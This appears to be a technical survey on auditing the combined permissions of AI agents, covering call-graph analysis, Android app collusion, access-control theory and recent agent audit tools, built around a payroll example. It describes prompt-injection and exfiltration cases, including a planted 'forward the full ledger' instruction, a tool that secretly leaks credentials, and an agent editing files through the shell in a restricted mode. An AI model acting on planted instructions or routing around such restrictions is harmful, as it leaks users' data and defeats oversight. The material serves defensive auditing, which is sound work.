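# Auditing composed permissions in AI agent systems that have no static call graph

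## How permissions combine, and how a call-graph audit finds the total

A permission audit reviews what a piece of software can do to the files, accounts and networks around it. Organisations run one before they install a program, and sometimes again after an incident. Audits are difficult because software components call one another, so a component whose own permissions look harmless may cause harm through others. The composed permissions of a set of components are everything they can do together, including effects that none of them can produce alone. More than twenty years ago, researchers worked out how to compute this total for ordinary programs by finding which parts of the program can call which others and adding up the permissions along the calls. The same question arises for AI agents, but an agent chooses its next step while it runs, so its code does not determine in advance which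 permissions it will use together.

### Agents, tools and skills

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action. The developer gives the model a goal and a list of operations, called tools, each with a short description. A tool might query a database, edit a file, make a web request, send an email or run a shell command. The model writes a structured request for one tool, the surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model chooses again. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, counts reading as a tool call as well as writing, because both reach outside the model and need someone's permission.

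A skill is a package that extends an agent. It consists of a text file of instructions, often with scripts attached, and users download it from a public registry much as they would a browser extension. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies one such registry, ClawHub. It points out that a user's skills all run in the same session, so the agent gets the union of what the skills can do. The paper treats this as a worst case, since some systems keep skills apart or ask the user to confirm. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent, the orchestrator, starts to do part of a job. It may have its own instructions, memory and credentials (the keys or tokens that a service accepts as proof of who is asking).

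### Permission, authority and the confused deputy

Suppose that Ana, who runs payroll at a small firm, asks an agent to mail each department head a summary of salary costs. The agent has one tool that can only read the salary ledger and another that can send mail to any address but can't access the ledger. A permission is an operation that a component may perform directly on a resource, and neither tool's permissions look alarming on their own. But the agent can read the ledger with one tool and paste the contents into a message with the other, so it could send every salary in the firm to a stranger. A component's authority is wider than its permissions, because it includes every effect the component can bring about, whether directly or by getting other components to act.

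Permission and authority can differ greatly. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a file of credentials, and worked out which participants in several coding agents could bring each one about. One of those agents, OpenCode, has a Plan mode that restricts the main agent's use of the built-in file editor, and a Build mode meant for making changes. Chen and colleagues found that both modes reach the same 537 outcomes without the user's participation, even though Plan looks more restricted in the settings. In Plan mode, the main agent can still edit files through the shell, and it can pass work to other agents that have the same shell access.

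Ana's request also involves delegation. She lets the orchestrator act for her, the orchestrator starts a sub-agent to write the messages, and the sub-agent uses the mail tool. This sequence of grants, from a person through one or more agents to the component that acts, is a delegation chain. Surapani and colleagues keep it separate from the record of where each piece of content came from, and Ana's case shows why. Suppose the sub-agent searches the firm's mailbox for the department heads' addresses and opens a letter from outside containing the sentence "forward the full ledger to this address". The letter's author is not in the delegation chain, but if the model follows the sentence, the ledger leaves the firm under Ana's authority.

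Security engineers call a component in this position a confused deputy. It has legitimate permissions, and someone leads it to use them for a party who has no right to the result. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, in which Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave the compiler a licence to write in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the billing information was lost.

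Hardy traced the loss to a compiler that held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to state which one it was using for a given write. He also remarked that the code for debugging output was correct until someone granted the licence. To notice the problem, an engineer would have had to examine every situation where the compiler wrote a file.

### Adding up permissions over a call graph

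For a program whose code is at hand, a machine can do much of that examining. The starting point is a call graph, a diagram with one node for each procedure in the program and an arrow from f to g wherever f can call g. Write own(f) for the permissions that f uses in its own code, and P(f) for everything that can happen once f starts to run. The audit rule is then:

P(f) = own(f) together with P(g) for every g that f can call.

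A small payroll program illustrates the rule. Its entry point, main, calls report. The function report calls read_ledger, which reads the salary ledger, and send_mail, which connects to the mail server. If the server does not answer, send_mail calls retry, which writes the message to a queue file and then calls send_mail again. Neither main nor report accesses any resource directly.

The rule seems circular here, because P(send_mail) depends on P(retry) and P(retry) depends on P(send_mail). To resolve this, the audit starts with each function's own permissions. In each round, it applies the rule to all five functions at once, using the values from the previous round, and it stops when a round changes nothing.

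| Function | Start: own(f) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| main | none | none | ledger, mail | ledger, mail, queue | ledger, mail, queue |
| report | none | ledger, mail | ledger, mail, queue | ledger, mail, queue | ledger, mail, queue |
| read_ledger | ledger | ledger | ledger | ledger | ledger |
| send_mail | mail | mail, queue | mail, queue | mail, queue | mail, queue |
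| retry | queue | mail, queue | mail, queue | mail, queue | mail, queue |

In round 1, report gains the permissions of the two functions it calls, and send_mail and retry gain each other's. main gains nothing yet, because report had no permissions at the start. In round 2, report gains the queue permission through send_mail, and main gains the permissions report held after round 1. In round 3, main gains the queue permission. Round 4 changes nothing, so the result is a fixpoint, which means that further rounds would not change it either. The auditor can now conclude that anyone who starts this program runs code that can read the salary ledger and send mail.

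The calculation must stop. With five functions and three permissions, a column can hold at most fifteen entries, and three are there at the start. Each round takes unions of sets, so it can add entries but never remove them. At most twelve rounds can therefore change anything, and the round after the last change adds nothing, which shows that the calculation is finished. The same argument applies to any program with finitely many functions and permissions.

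The calculation must also start from the functions' own permissions and add only what the rule requires. If somebody added "delete the ledger" to P(send_mail), P(retry) and the sets of the functions above them, every equation would still hold, because send_mail and retry would each inherit the permission from the other. Yet no code in the program deletes anything. Starting from own(f) gives the smallest solution, which contains only permissions that some function actually uses.

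### Soundness and precision

How far an auditor can rely on the total depends on the analysis's soundness and precision. An analysis is sound if it includes every path the program can take. It is precise if it reports few false paths, which are combinations the program can never carry out.

The audit's soundness depends on the graph having an arrow for every call. If the person who drew the payroll graph had missed the call from report to send_mail, even a careful calculation would have reached a fixpoint that gave main only the ledger permission. The program would have appeared to read salaries without emailing them.

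The total is also imprecise because the rule collects permissions without following the data from one function to the next. The total for main would be the same if report read the ledger only to check that the month's entries were complete and then mailed out the words "payroll finished". The rule also counts calls that never happen, such as those behind a condition that is always false. Analysts generally accept this imprecision and build the graph as an over-approximation, a model that includes every behaviour that can happen and possibly some that cannot. They deal with the false alarms afterwards.

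### Access rights in Java

The method had its first large practical test on Java. Java 2 checked permissions while a program ran. When code tried to open a file, the system looked at the whole stack of methods waiting for the result and refused if any of them came from code without the right to that file. Administrators mostly worked out which rights to grant by running the program, waiting for a refusal, granting one more right and running it again. Tests rarely cover every path, so some refusals turned up only after deployment, and administrators who wanted to avoid them granted far too many rights.

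Koved, Pistoia and Kershenbaum (2002), in *Access Rights Analysis for Java*, replaced the trials with the calculation above. Their rule gives each node the permission it checks itself plus the permissions of every node it can reach. Since real graphs contain cycles, they compute a fixpoint, and they show that visiting the nodes in a different order doesn't change the result. The largest example in their table, part of a business benchmark, drew on 21,291 classes and took 101 seconds on an ordinary PC of the time.

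Koved and colleagues put most of their effort into precision. The simplest ways of building a call graph gave useless results: with one of them, every class that needed any permission appeared to need every kind of permission in Java. Much of the trouble came from shared code. When one method tries to read a file and another tries to write a different file, both requests pass through the same checking routine, and a graph with a single node for that routine attributes both permissions to both methods. The researchers split such nodes by caller and arguments. When the analysis cannot tell which permission a method will need, it includes every possibility, so a method that opens one of two files depending on a random number is listed as needing access to both.

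The rule Koved and colleagues use needs one change for an audit of authority. In Java, a trusted library can use a privileged block to open a file even when the code further up the stack has no right to it. Their rule stops passing permissions up the stack at such a block, which is correct for finding the rights an administrator must grant, because those callers need none. But the callers can still cause the library to open the file, so an auditor who wants to know what they can bring about has to keep passing permissions up past the block.

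By 2015 the technique was accurate enough for commercial certification. Centonze, Pistoia and Tripp (2015) reported in *Access-rights Analysis in the Presence of Subjects* that their tool missed no required permission in the libraries they analysed, had a 5% false-alarm rate, and took an average of 103 seconds per library. An application server they corrected with it later received a Common Criteria security certificate.

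### Permission leaks between Android apps

An analyst receives a Java program, however large, as one body of code. Phones posed a harder problem, because their apps were written independently and each owner installed a different set. Android isolates apps from one another and lets them interact through messages called intents. An intent can name its recipient, or it can only describe an action, such as "view this web page", and let the operating system find an app that offers it. In the second case, the sender's code contains no call to the receiving app, and the arrow between them in the call graph exists only once both apps are on the same phone.

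*COVERT* (Bagheri, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2015) recovered those arrows from what the apps declared. Every Android app carries a manifest, a file that lists its components, the permissions it requests and most of the kinds of intent it accepts. COVERT reads the manifest, searches the app's compiled code for the intents it sends and any receivers it registers while running, and records the result as a small formal model. A solver then combines the models of all the apps on a phone with a model of Android's rules and looks for a path on which one app uses another's permission. The paper's worked example is a confused deputy. An app without permission to make phone calls sends an intent to an app that has it, and the second app dials a premium-rate number without checking which app sent the intent.

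Bagheri and colleagues applied existing security rules for single apps to known malware. One rule forbids an app from having permission both to receive and to write text messages. They found 30 problems when they checked each app alone, and 52 when they extended the rules to apps that could pool their permissions.

COVERT issued 30 warnings for a set of 50 open-source apps, and the researchers confirmed 18 of them by reading the code, a precision of 60%. They put the precision of an earlier tool, which analyzed apps one at a time, at 27.6%. One false alarm involved a relaxation app whose intents a text-messaging app would accept. The permissions matched, but the intents lacked the fields the messaging app needed to send anything. The analysis was also not fully sound, because an app that loads new code while running can do things that the installed package doesn't reveal.

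Two years later, *MR-Droid* (Liu, Cai and colleagues) applied the approach at the scale of an app store. They analysed 11,996 popular apps in under 25 hours on 15 machines and found 12,986,254 pairs with at least one possible link. Where the analysis could not determine what an intent contained, they linked it to every app that might receive it. They also kept unlikely links, reasoning that apps which collude on purpose would choose rare ones. They found apps that did this, including a reader app that had a second app scan the local wireless network, which the reader app had no permission to do itself. It used a custom action name that hardly any other app would respond to.

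Keeping every link produces far more pairs of apps than anyone can inspect, so Liu and colleagues sorted the possibly colluding pairs by risk. They rated 6 pairs as high risk and confirmed all 6 by hand. They rated 169 as medium risk and confirmed 14. They examined 10 of the nearly 13 million remaining pairs and found no collusion. The ranking seems to put real cases near the top, but 10 pairs are far too few to show that the rest are harmless. Because they looked only at pairs, they would miss an attack that needs three apps.

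Both Android projects could draw the arrows in their call graphs before any app ran because the rule for delivering a message was fixed and public. The operating system matched each intent against the interfaces that the apps had declared, and because this matching was deterministic, an analyst could do it in advance. Wang and colleagues model their study of agent skills on the two projects, but they note that skills are connected by a language model, whose choices vary with the wording of the request.

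## Why the call-graph calculation does not carry over to agents

Suppose that Ana's payroll agent has five tools. The tool read_ledger reads the salary ledger, read_inbox reads the firm's mailbox, summarise shortens whatever text it receives, send_mail sends a message to any address, and http_post sends data to any web address. The program around the language model is ordinary code, so an auditor can draw its call graph. It is a small graph. The main function starts a loop, and the loop sends the conversation so far to the model and then runs the tool that the model requests. All five tools hang from that last step, which can be as short as one line:

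`result = tools[request.name](request.arguments)`

Here, `tools` is a table of functions, and `request` is what the model has just written. The auditor can see that the line calls some function in the table, but the code does not determine which functions it calls, in what order, how often or with what arguments.

In the earlier payroll program, the report function called read_ledger and send_mail because a programmer had written both calls. The agent's tools never call one another, and each returns its result to the loop. The call graph therefore has no arrow from read_ledger to send_mail, even though the auditor is worried about a run that reads the ledger and then mails it to a stranger.

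*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in programs built with agent frameworks, which are libraries that supply the loop and the table. In its example, the developer puts an email tool in a list and passes the list to the function that sets up an agent. The framework lets that agent use everything in the list. An analysis that looks only for function calls finds none between the agent and the email tool.

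### Reflection and higher-order functions

Call sites with unknown targets are common in ordinary programs too. Many languages allow higher-order functions, which receive another function as an argument and call it. For example, a sorting routine may accept any function that compares two items. To find out what the routine can call, an analysis traces function values through the program from where they are created to where they are used.

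Reflection is closer to what an agent does. A program that uses reflection looks up a method by its name, stored as text, and then calls whatever it finds. If the name is written in the code or in a configuration file, an analyst can often recover it. If the user types the name while the program runs, the analyst must either draw an arrow to every method the name could match or omit the arrows and leave the graph incomplete. Developers of Java tools have put a lot of work into the recoverable cases, and Wang, Hou and colleagues cite several analysers that model reflection in Spring, a widely used Java framework.

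The line of code that runs an agent's tools looks up a function by name, as reflection does, in a table that stores functions as values. In an ordinary program, an analyst can trace the name back through assignments and conditions, each of which can rule out some targets. In an agent, the trace stops at the model's reply, which depends on the model's weights and all the text in the conversation, and can differ between two runs on the same text. A user who types a name at a keyboard has chosen it, but some of the text that shapes the model's reply may come from strangers, such as the author of a letter in the firm's mailbox.

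In one respect, the agent is easier to analyse than a program that relies heavily on reflection. A reflective call in a large Java system might reach any of thousands of methods, but the agent's loop can call only the tools in its table. If the table holds five tools and never changes, five arrows in the call graph cover every tool call the loop can make.

### The conditions of the calculation

The total for the earlier payroll program was reliable because the code fixed which functions called which, the auditor knew every function, each function had known effects, permissions only accumulated, and the auditor could inspect all of the code. Agents can break each of these conditions, and the consequences depend on which one they break.

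Code fixes the arrows in a static call graph, but the connections in an agent depend on how the model interprets the task. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) represents the possible connections between skills as a graph that changes with the task and the session. A skill that lists files and a skill that writes reports may be unconnected in one task, while in another the file names go into the report. The graph's arrows stand for influence, which is broader than a function call. For example, if a security-checking skill reports that a package looks safe, the agent may then install the package with another skill, even if nothing from the report appears in the installation command.

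The model relies on descriptions to pick a tool, much as Android relied on the interfaces that apps declared. But Android used a fixed matching rule, and nobody can write down a rule that determines the model's choice from the descriptions and the conversation. The auditor can only include every choice that the program permits.

The calculation requires a known set of functions, but some agents install tools during a run or start sub-agents whose number depends on the job. Ana's agent might start one sub-agent for each department, then download a skill that turns the summaries into PDF files. A graph drawn before the run has no node for the skill and no arrows into or out of it. The proof that the calculation stops also assumes a finite number of functions and permissions, so it does not apply to an agent that can keep adding both.

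Sub-agents are a lesser problem than downloaded skills that bring their own credentials. In AuthorityLens, Chen and colleagues group participants by what the system authorises them to do, so ten sub-agents with identical rights belong to one class. They prove that their overall measures of a system's authority have an exact finite description even when the number of participants grows without limit. In Codex, one of the coding agents they examined, a child assistant has the same authority score as the assistant that started it, and is just another holder of authority the system had already granted. However, the proof assumes that the settings and authorization rules stay fixed, and a downloaded skill with its own credentials could well change them.

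The call-graph calculation relies on knowing what each step can do. The tool read_ledger does the same thing each time, but http_post sends whatever the model writes to whatever address the model chooses. The effect then depends on the receiving server, which might store the data, publish it or start a bank transfer. If a Java method might open either of two files, an auditor can list both, but an auditor can't list everything that a request to an arbitrary web address might set off.

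The model is also a step itself, because it rewrites data between tools. Suppose Ana asks for the average salary in each department, and one department has a single employee. The average is then that person's salary, and the message reveals it without quoting a line of the ledger. In ordinary code, an analysis can trace a value through each assignment to find which inputs affected an output. But anything in the conversation may affect what the model writes, so a cautious analysis has to treat every output as affected by every input. In *AgentRaft*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) study agents that send out more data than the user intended. They expect methods based on static code to fail for this reason, so they track the data in live runs.

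The calculation never removes a permission from a total, but real grants expire, and people revoke them. Suppose Ana lets the agent read the ledger in the morning, withdraws that permission at noon, and gives the agent access to the mail server at two. The agent never holds both permissions at once, yet the audit reports them together.

That alarm may be correct, because the agent may have kept the salaries in its conversation history or in a file, and revoking access to the ledger does not remove them. In that case, the union describes the agent's access more accurately than a list of the permissions in force at two o'clock. The union is wrong if the agent no longer has the data, for instance because each job starts with an empty memory, and an auditor can't distinguish the two cases from a union without dates. Revocation can also lead an agent to use a different tool. If the mail server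 rejects a message because the permission has expired, the model may try http_post. An audit that counted both tools from the start already covers this.

The Java and Android researchers had the code of everything they analysed, but an agent may pass work to an agent that another organisation runs. If Ana's agent asks a bank's agent to check an account number, her auditor sees only the request and the reply. The bank's agent may keep the data or pass it to a third firm. Lin and colleagues met the same limit and built their own test agents because they could not record the internal steps of commercial ones. An auditor can leave the bank's agent out of the graph, which omits real paths, or assume that it may do anything, which makes the permission total too large to be of much use.

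### The payroll job with five tools

An auditor can still run the calculation on Ana's agent by changing what the arrows mean. An arrow from one tool to another now means that the second can run at some point after the first in the same conversation. P(f) then stands for everything that can happen from the moment f runs. Since the code allows any order, each of the five tools gets an arrow to each of the other four, for a total of 20 arrows.

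| Tool | Start: own permissions | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_ledger | ledger | ledger, inbox, mail, web | ledger, inbox, mail, web |
| read_inbox | inbox | ledger, inbox, mail, web | ledger, inbox, mail, web |
| summarise | none | ledger, inbox, mail, web | ledger, inbox, mail, web |
| send_mail | mail | ledger, inbox, mail, web | ledger, inbox, mail, web |
| http_post | web | ledger, inbox, mail, web | ledger, inbox, mail, web |

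After one round, all five tools have every permission, and the second round confirms that nothing more will change. The calculation reaches its fixpoint sooner than it did for the ordinary program, but the result is the same for every tool. Even summarise, which has no access to anything, ends up with the full list, because a run that has just used summarise can go on to use any other tool. The auditor learns only that the agent can do everything its tools can do, which was already clear from the list of tools.

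Ana's job needs only two of the 20 arrows, from read_ledger to summarise and from summarise to send_mail. If a programmer had written those three steps as fixed code, the total permissions would have covered only the ledger and the mail server, not the inbox or the web. With 15 tools, the monthly salary mailing would still need two arrows, but the total number of arrows would rise to 15 × 14 = 210, and the number of ways to run three different tools in a row would rise from 60 to 2,730.

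More accurate arrows between tools would solve only part of the problem. A run that mails the summaries to the department heads and a run that mails them to a stranger use the same three tools in the same order. They differ only in the address, which the model writes. A graph of tools can distinguish these runs only if it also records the arguments and where they came from.

The result depends heavily on whether the set of tools is closed. If the auditor knows every tool and what each can do, drawing all the arrows gives a sound total, because no order of calls can fall outside it, though the total is less precise. Wang, Hou and colleagues accept some of that imprecision when they recover graphs from agent code, and other researchers compute a closure over the capabilities of all the tools. Both approaches reflect the view that an audit should establish the worst case before deployment.

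If tools can be added during a run, the audit is no longer sound, because a graph drawn beforehand cannot contain paths through a tool that nobody knew about. Wang, Hou and colleagues name dynamic tool binding, where the program attaches tools to an agent as it runs, as one cause of the risks their analysis missed. The auditor could restore soundness on paper by adding an "unknown tool" node with every permission that anyone might grant, but the audit's result would then include all of those permissions rather than only what these five tools can do.

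### Whether a right can ever reach a given party

Two results from the 1970s give very different answers to the question of how far permissions can spread when programs can pass them on. Both are relevant to AI agents that delegate.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, described a system's permissions as a table called the access matrix. It has a row for each subject, meaning a user or process, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. A command checks that certain rights are present, and then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. In one of their examples, the owner of a file can give another process the right to read it and later take that right back. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, from a given starting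 table, can add a particular right to a cell that did not already have it.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. They built a set of commands that imitates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol on the square becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. Another right marks which square the machine is reading and what state it is in. Each move becomes a command that deletes the old rights and enters the new ones. When the machine needs a new square, the command also creates a subject. A certain right then appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will reach that state.

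The proof depends on commands that can create things. Without them, the table has a fixed size and an algorithm can search all its possible contents, but Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem is still complete for polynomial space, which probably means that the time it needs grows exponentially. They also found one decidable class of systems that allows creation. Each command in that class performs a single operation, so a process cannot create a file and become its owner in one command, and they considered the class too restricted to model interesting systems. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, traced an error in one of the proofs about this class to the assumption that an analysis can ignore deletion and treat rights as if they only accumulated.

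The take-grant model allows far fewer rules, which gives a better answer. It represents subjects and objects as points and rights as labelled arrows between them. The "take" right over y lets x copy any right that y holds, and the "grant" right over y lets x give y any right that x holds. A subject can also create new subjects and objects and give up its own rights. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) presents the model as a response to the 1976 result.

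When every point in the graph is a subject, p can obtain a right over q if a chain of take and grant arrows connects p to a subject that already has that right. The direction of the arrows does not matter, so rights can flow from a sub-agent up to an orchestrator even when the grant arrow points down to the sub-agent. One of Snyder's examples, put in agent terms, shows how. The orchestrator creates a credential store and gives the sub-agent the right to put things in it. The sub-agent places its own right in the store, and the orchestrator takes it out.

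*A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives a method that checks for a chain in time proportional to the size of the graph, which is little more than one pass through it. Snyder reports that a linear-time test also exists when the graph contains passive objects, although the conditions are more complicated. The method works even though subjects can create new points without limit, so creation alone does not make the question undecidable. The 1976 proof also depends on the freedom to write commands of almost any kind.

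Neither result depends on whether a language model makes the choices. Harrison and colleagues already assumed that nobody knows in advance which command will come next, and their question covers every possible order. A model's unpredictability is therefore no reason to think that the safety question is harder for agents than it was for time-sharing computers. The difficulty depends on the rules for passing on rights. A platform where agents can create other agents and developers can add arbitrary delegation rules may be as hard to analyse as the general model, while one with a fixed set of tools and no delegation is easy. Undecidability also doesn't prevent an auditor from proving that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this to ambiguity in the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but people have proved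 that particular grammars are not.

Agents make it harder to decide whom to trust. If an owner can hand out a right, the answer to the safety question is trivially "unsafe", so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing reliable subjects from the table before asking it. Ana's orchestrator belongs to the firm and works for her, but a letter in the mailbox can lead it to pass on rights that Ana never meant to share. An audit that removed the orchestrator as a reliable subject would miss that path.

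The take-grant model assumes the opposite, that every subject will cooperate in spreading a right. That is pessimistic for human users but more reasonable for agents that may follow instructions planted in what they read. Snyder also studies theft, in which the owner of a right never grants it to anyone but may help in other ways, and he notes that an owner could be duped into taking part. Such an owner resembles a confused deputy. An auditor could use his method for finding the smallest number of subjects who must act to work out how many agents an attacker has to mislead.

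On a platform whose delegation rules fit the take-grant model, an auditor could quickly find out which agents might obtain the right to open the salary ledger. The auditor would still not know where the salary data could go, because someone could receive it by email without that right.

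## The view that the worst case should be computed before deployment

An auditor can often work out which tool calls an agent's program permits, even though nobody can predict which ones the language model will make. Some researchers therefore want to audit agents before deployment. They build a model of everything the agent's code allows, search it for harmful paths, and repair what they find. Like analysts of Java and Android programs, they accept some false alarms so that they miss fewer real paths.

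### Paths that nobody has run

Their main argument is that a check that operates while an agent runs covers only the steps the agent takes. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts incoming email into urgent and normal, drafts a reply and sends it. A developer adds a drafting step for normal email but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so every normal email silently stops at the draft. A run-time check can't catch this until a normal email arrives, and tests that use only urgent email will pass. The mistake is obvious in a graph of the steps, because no arrow leaves the new drafting step. The same reasoning applies to a rarely used branch that skips a required approval.

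An audit of the code also doesn't depend on why the agent misbehaves. In *ACaM*, Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) examine what an agent can read, send out and pass on, whatever the cause. A planted instruction, a malicious tool and an honest mistake can all set off the same sequence of calls, and finding that sequence in the code covers all three. Some harm begins before the model has chosen anything. Two of the agents in their study load a saved data file at startup in a way that runs any code hidden in it, and a monitor that inspects the model's tool calls would miss this.

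Run-time defences also need information that somebody has to supply, such as which data is secret and must not leave, or which policy to enforce. Santra and colleagues suggest that a model built from the code could provide the policy. Like Xavier and colleagues, they want to keep run-time checks but leave fewer problems for them to catch.

### Recovering a workflow graph

Agents are easiest to analyse when their developers have written out the permitted steps. Frameworks record these steps differently. In LangGraph, the developer names each step and specifies the transitions between steps. In CrewAI, the developer lists tasks, and their order implies the transitions. Google's Agent Development Kit places agents inside containers that run them in sequence, in parallel or in a loop, while AutoGen sets which agent may speak after which. Xavier and colleagues wrote a converter for each of these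 frameworks. All four converters produce the same kind of graph, in which the nodes are steps, labelled as model calls, tools, branch points, human approvals and so on, and the arrows are the permitted transitions.

Most of the checks are simple searches. One search starts at the entry point and marks every step that the workflow can reach. Another starts at the exits and follows the arrows backwards, marking every step that can lead to an exit. If only the forward search marks a step, a run can enter that step but can never finish from there.

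The program checks whether an agent can avoid human approval by deleting every approval step and searching again from the entry point. Suppose Ana's payroll job is a workflow that reads the ledger, summarises it, waits for her approval and sends the mail. A developer later adds a shortcut for urgent corrections that goes straight from the summary to the mail tool. When the program deletes the approval step, the search still reaches the mail tool, and its path shows the developer where the gap is.

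Xavier and colleagues can also check the order of events. They turn a rule such as "a human review must follow every draft" into a small automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as events occur. The program then explores every combination of workflow step and automaton state. With 12 steps and two states, there are at most 24 combinations, so the search is quick.

Some of these rules are weaker than they appear. The paper's review rule is violated only when the agent writes a second draft before anyone has reviewed the first. A run that writes one draft and ends without a review does not violate it. The paper's rule for software deployments requires an approval after the deployment, because the rule language cannot refer to earlier events. To check that the approval comes first, an auditor has to use the search that deletes the approval steps.

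The team tested Agentproof on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps, which they wrote themselves based on common patterns and known mistakes from the frameworks' documentation. Agentproof found structural defects in five workflows, and ten had no human approval step, though the researchers acknowledge that some of the ten may not need one. They also compared the search of the graph with ten random runs of each workflow, and the search found one missing review that the random runs did not reveal. This supports the argument about coverage, but it is a single case in a set that the researchers designed to contain defects. They say their rates don't show how common such defects are in real products.

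The method also depends on accurate conversion. In LangGraph, the converter recognises a human approval step by the word "human" in its name. It would therefore mistake an approval step called "manager_review" for a model call and raise a false alarm. It would also mistake an automated step called "human_readable_summary" for an approval, which could hide a real gap.

The graph can show only the structure the developer has written down. Ana's original agent is a single loop with five tools, and any tool can follow any other, so these searches would have little to examine. They also don't cover what the model writes. If a framework lets an agent add steps during a run, someone has to check the graph again after each change.

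### Connections through prompts, tools and memory

Wang, Hou and colleagues built AGENTFLOW for agents whose connections lie in framework settings and shared storage. Its graph has nodes for agents, prompts, models, tools, memories and policies such as a required approval. The edges show which parts belong to an agent and where control and data may flow.

In their example, a research agent can search the web but has no email tool. It can hand the job over to an operations agent, which can send email. AGENTFLOW draws a control arrow from the first agent to the second because it has a definition of what the framework's handoff declaration does. The agents also share a stored session, so the graph includes a path on which the first writes something and the second reads it. The email tool requires approval, which appears as a node on the way to the tool. To cover five frameworks, the researchers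 had to write definitions for 143 constructs like the handoff declaration.

AGENTFLOW then searches for "prompt-to-tool risks", which it reports when text from a prompt can reach an agent, control can pass from that agent to a sensitive tool, and the agent's output can become part of the tool's arguments. In a search of 5,399 Python projects from GitHub, it reported 4,357 risks in 238 of them (4.4%). The median project took about 14 seconds.

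Two of the researchers read the code behind 100 of the reports and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed, but AGENTFLOW had overestimated what the tool could do. Thirteen of these 25 cases involved only reading local files, and seven involved read-only database queries.

Some of those 20 cases may deserve another look in an audit of composed permissions. A read-only operation may be harmless at the end of a path but dangerous when another tool can send out what it returns. Ana's ledger tool, for example, can only read, but it supplies the first half of the leak that worries her auditor.

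The two researchers also read 100 agents with powerful tools but no reported risk, and found nine risks that AGENTFLOW had missed. Custom command wrappers and tools attached at runtime caused some of these misses, and over-approximation can't make up for connections that are missing from the graph. If such unreported agents greatly outnumber the reported ones, the analysis could miss more risks than it finds.

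### What the tools' own code can do

AGENTFLOW records that an agent can use a tool, but it does not trace everything that happens inside the tool. Santra and colleagues show why that matters with a weather tool that returns a forecast, as its description says, but also reads a credentials file and sends the contents to an outside server. The model is given only the description, so every question about the weather leaks the credentials.

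The ACaM system first uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, to split the program into components and the channels that carry data in and out of them. A component may be a tool, the main loop or a helper function, and a channel may be a file, a network request or a shared variable. It then applies fixed rules to label each channel as public, internal or secret. A language model reviews the labels and can make a label more restrictive, but never less.

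ACaM then follows the labelled data through the code and fills in 19 standard properties for each component, such as whether it reads a secret or runs generated code. Static analysis determines most of these properties, and the language model determines those that depend on what the code means. For example, a branch that tests a user's role may protect a privilege, while a branch that tests the user's language does not, although both branches have the same form. The model receives one component at a time and can't change the answers from static analysis.

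Some answers depend on another component. In the paper's main example, a tool called get_news uses a secret token to fetch headlines and stores the token in a variable that all the tools share. A second tool, sync_prefs, sends the whole variable to a server that stores the user's preferences. Each tool does its own job, but together they send the token to a server that doesn't need it. ACaM records answers that depend on another component as conditions and resolves them in a final calculation.

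| Property | After examining each tool | After the final calculation |
|---|---|---|
| get_news reads a secret | yes | yes |
| get_news leaks a secret itself | no | no |
| get_news takes part in a leak through shared data | only if sync_prefs leaks | yes |
| sync_prefs reads a secret | only if get_news stores one | yes |
| sync_prefs leaks a secret | only if get_news stores one | yes |

ACaM finds that get_news stores a secret. This settles both answers for sync_prefs, which in turn settle the remaining answer for get_news. The calculation must reach a fixpoint because a settled answer never changes.

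This result gives an auditor more information than the earlier table for Ana's agent, where every tool ended up with every permission. ACaM distinguishes between a secret that a tool uses internally and one that the tool returns to the model. The token never reaches the model, so the model can't copy it into a message. But in Ana's agent, read_ledger returns the salaries to the model. ACaM assumes the worst about the model's choices, so it would have to treat every tool that can send data out as a possible leak.

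Santra and colleagues collected 43 real agents from GitHub. For a controlled test, they took ten of these and made 14 altered versions with hidden leaks. They worked out the correct properties of all 24 by hand and measured accuracy with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when a system misses capabilities or reports false ones. ACaM scored 0.983, compared with 0.934 for its static analysis alone. Language models alone scored 0.814, even with the best of 12 set-ups chosen for each agent.

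The researchers also measured how well each method reconstructed the hidden leaks. ACaM scored 0.980 and the best language model 0.903. The models usually identified the secret and the place where it left, but 40% of the time they failed to give the full sequence of steps between the two, compared with 7% for ACaM. The researchers designed these leaks themselves, so the scores may not apply to other kinds of leaks.

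In the 43 unaltered agents, ACaM found 123 critical paths, of which 107 could let an attacker run code and 16 exposed credentials. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 123 exist in the code, and they built working attacks for ten findings of critical or high severity. Only a second language-model agent confirmed the less severe paths, which number about 1,800. It accepted 99.4% of the high-severity candidates, and its rate of wrong acceptances is unknown. Most of these paths (1,692) let outside text reach and influence the model, and almost any agent that reads web pages or mail will have some.

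ACaM's worst case also has gaps. The tool covers only Python and can't examine a remote service whose code is unavailable. When it can't resolve a piece of code, it reports "unknown" rather than "safe". But if a program builds a file name at runtime, ACaM labels the file as internal by default and may miss a secret in it. The language model can also wrongly answer "no" to a question that static analysis left open, which could hide a real leak.

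### From a possible path to a working attack

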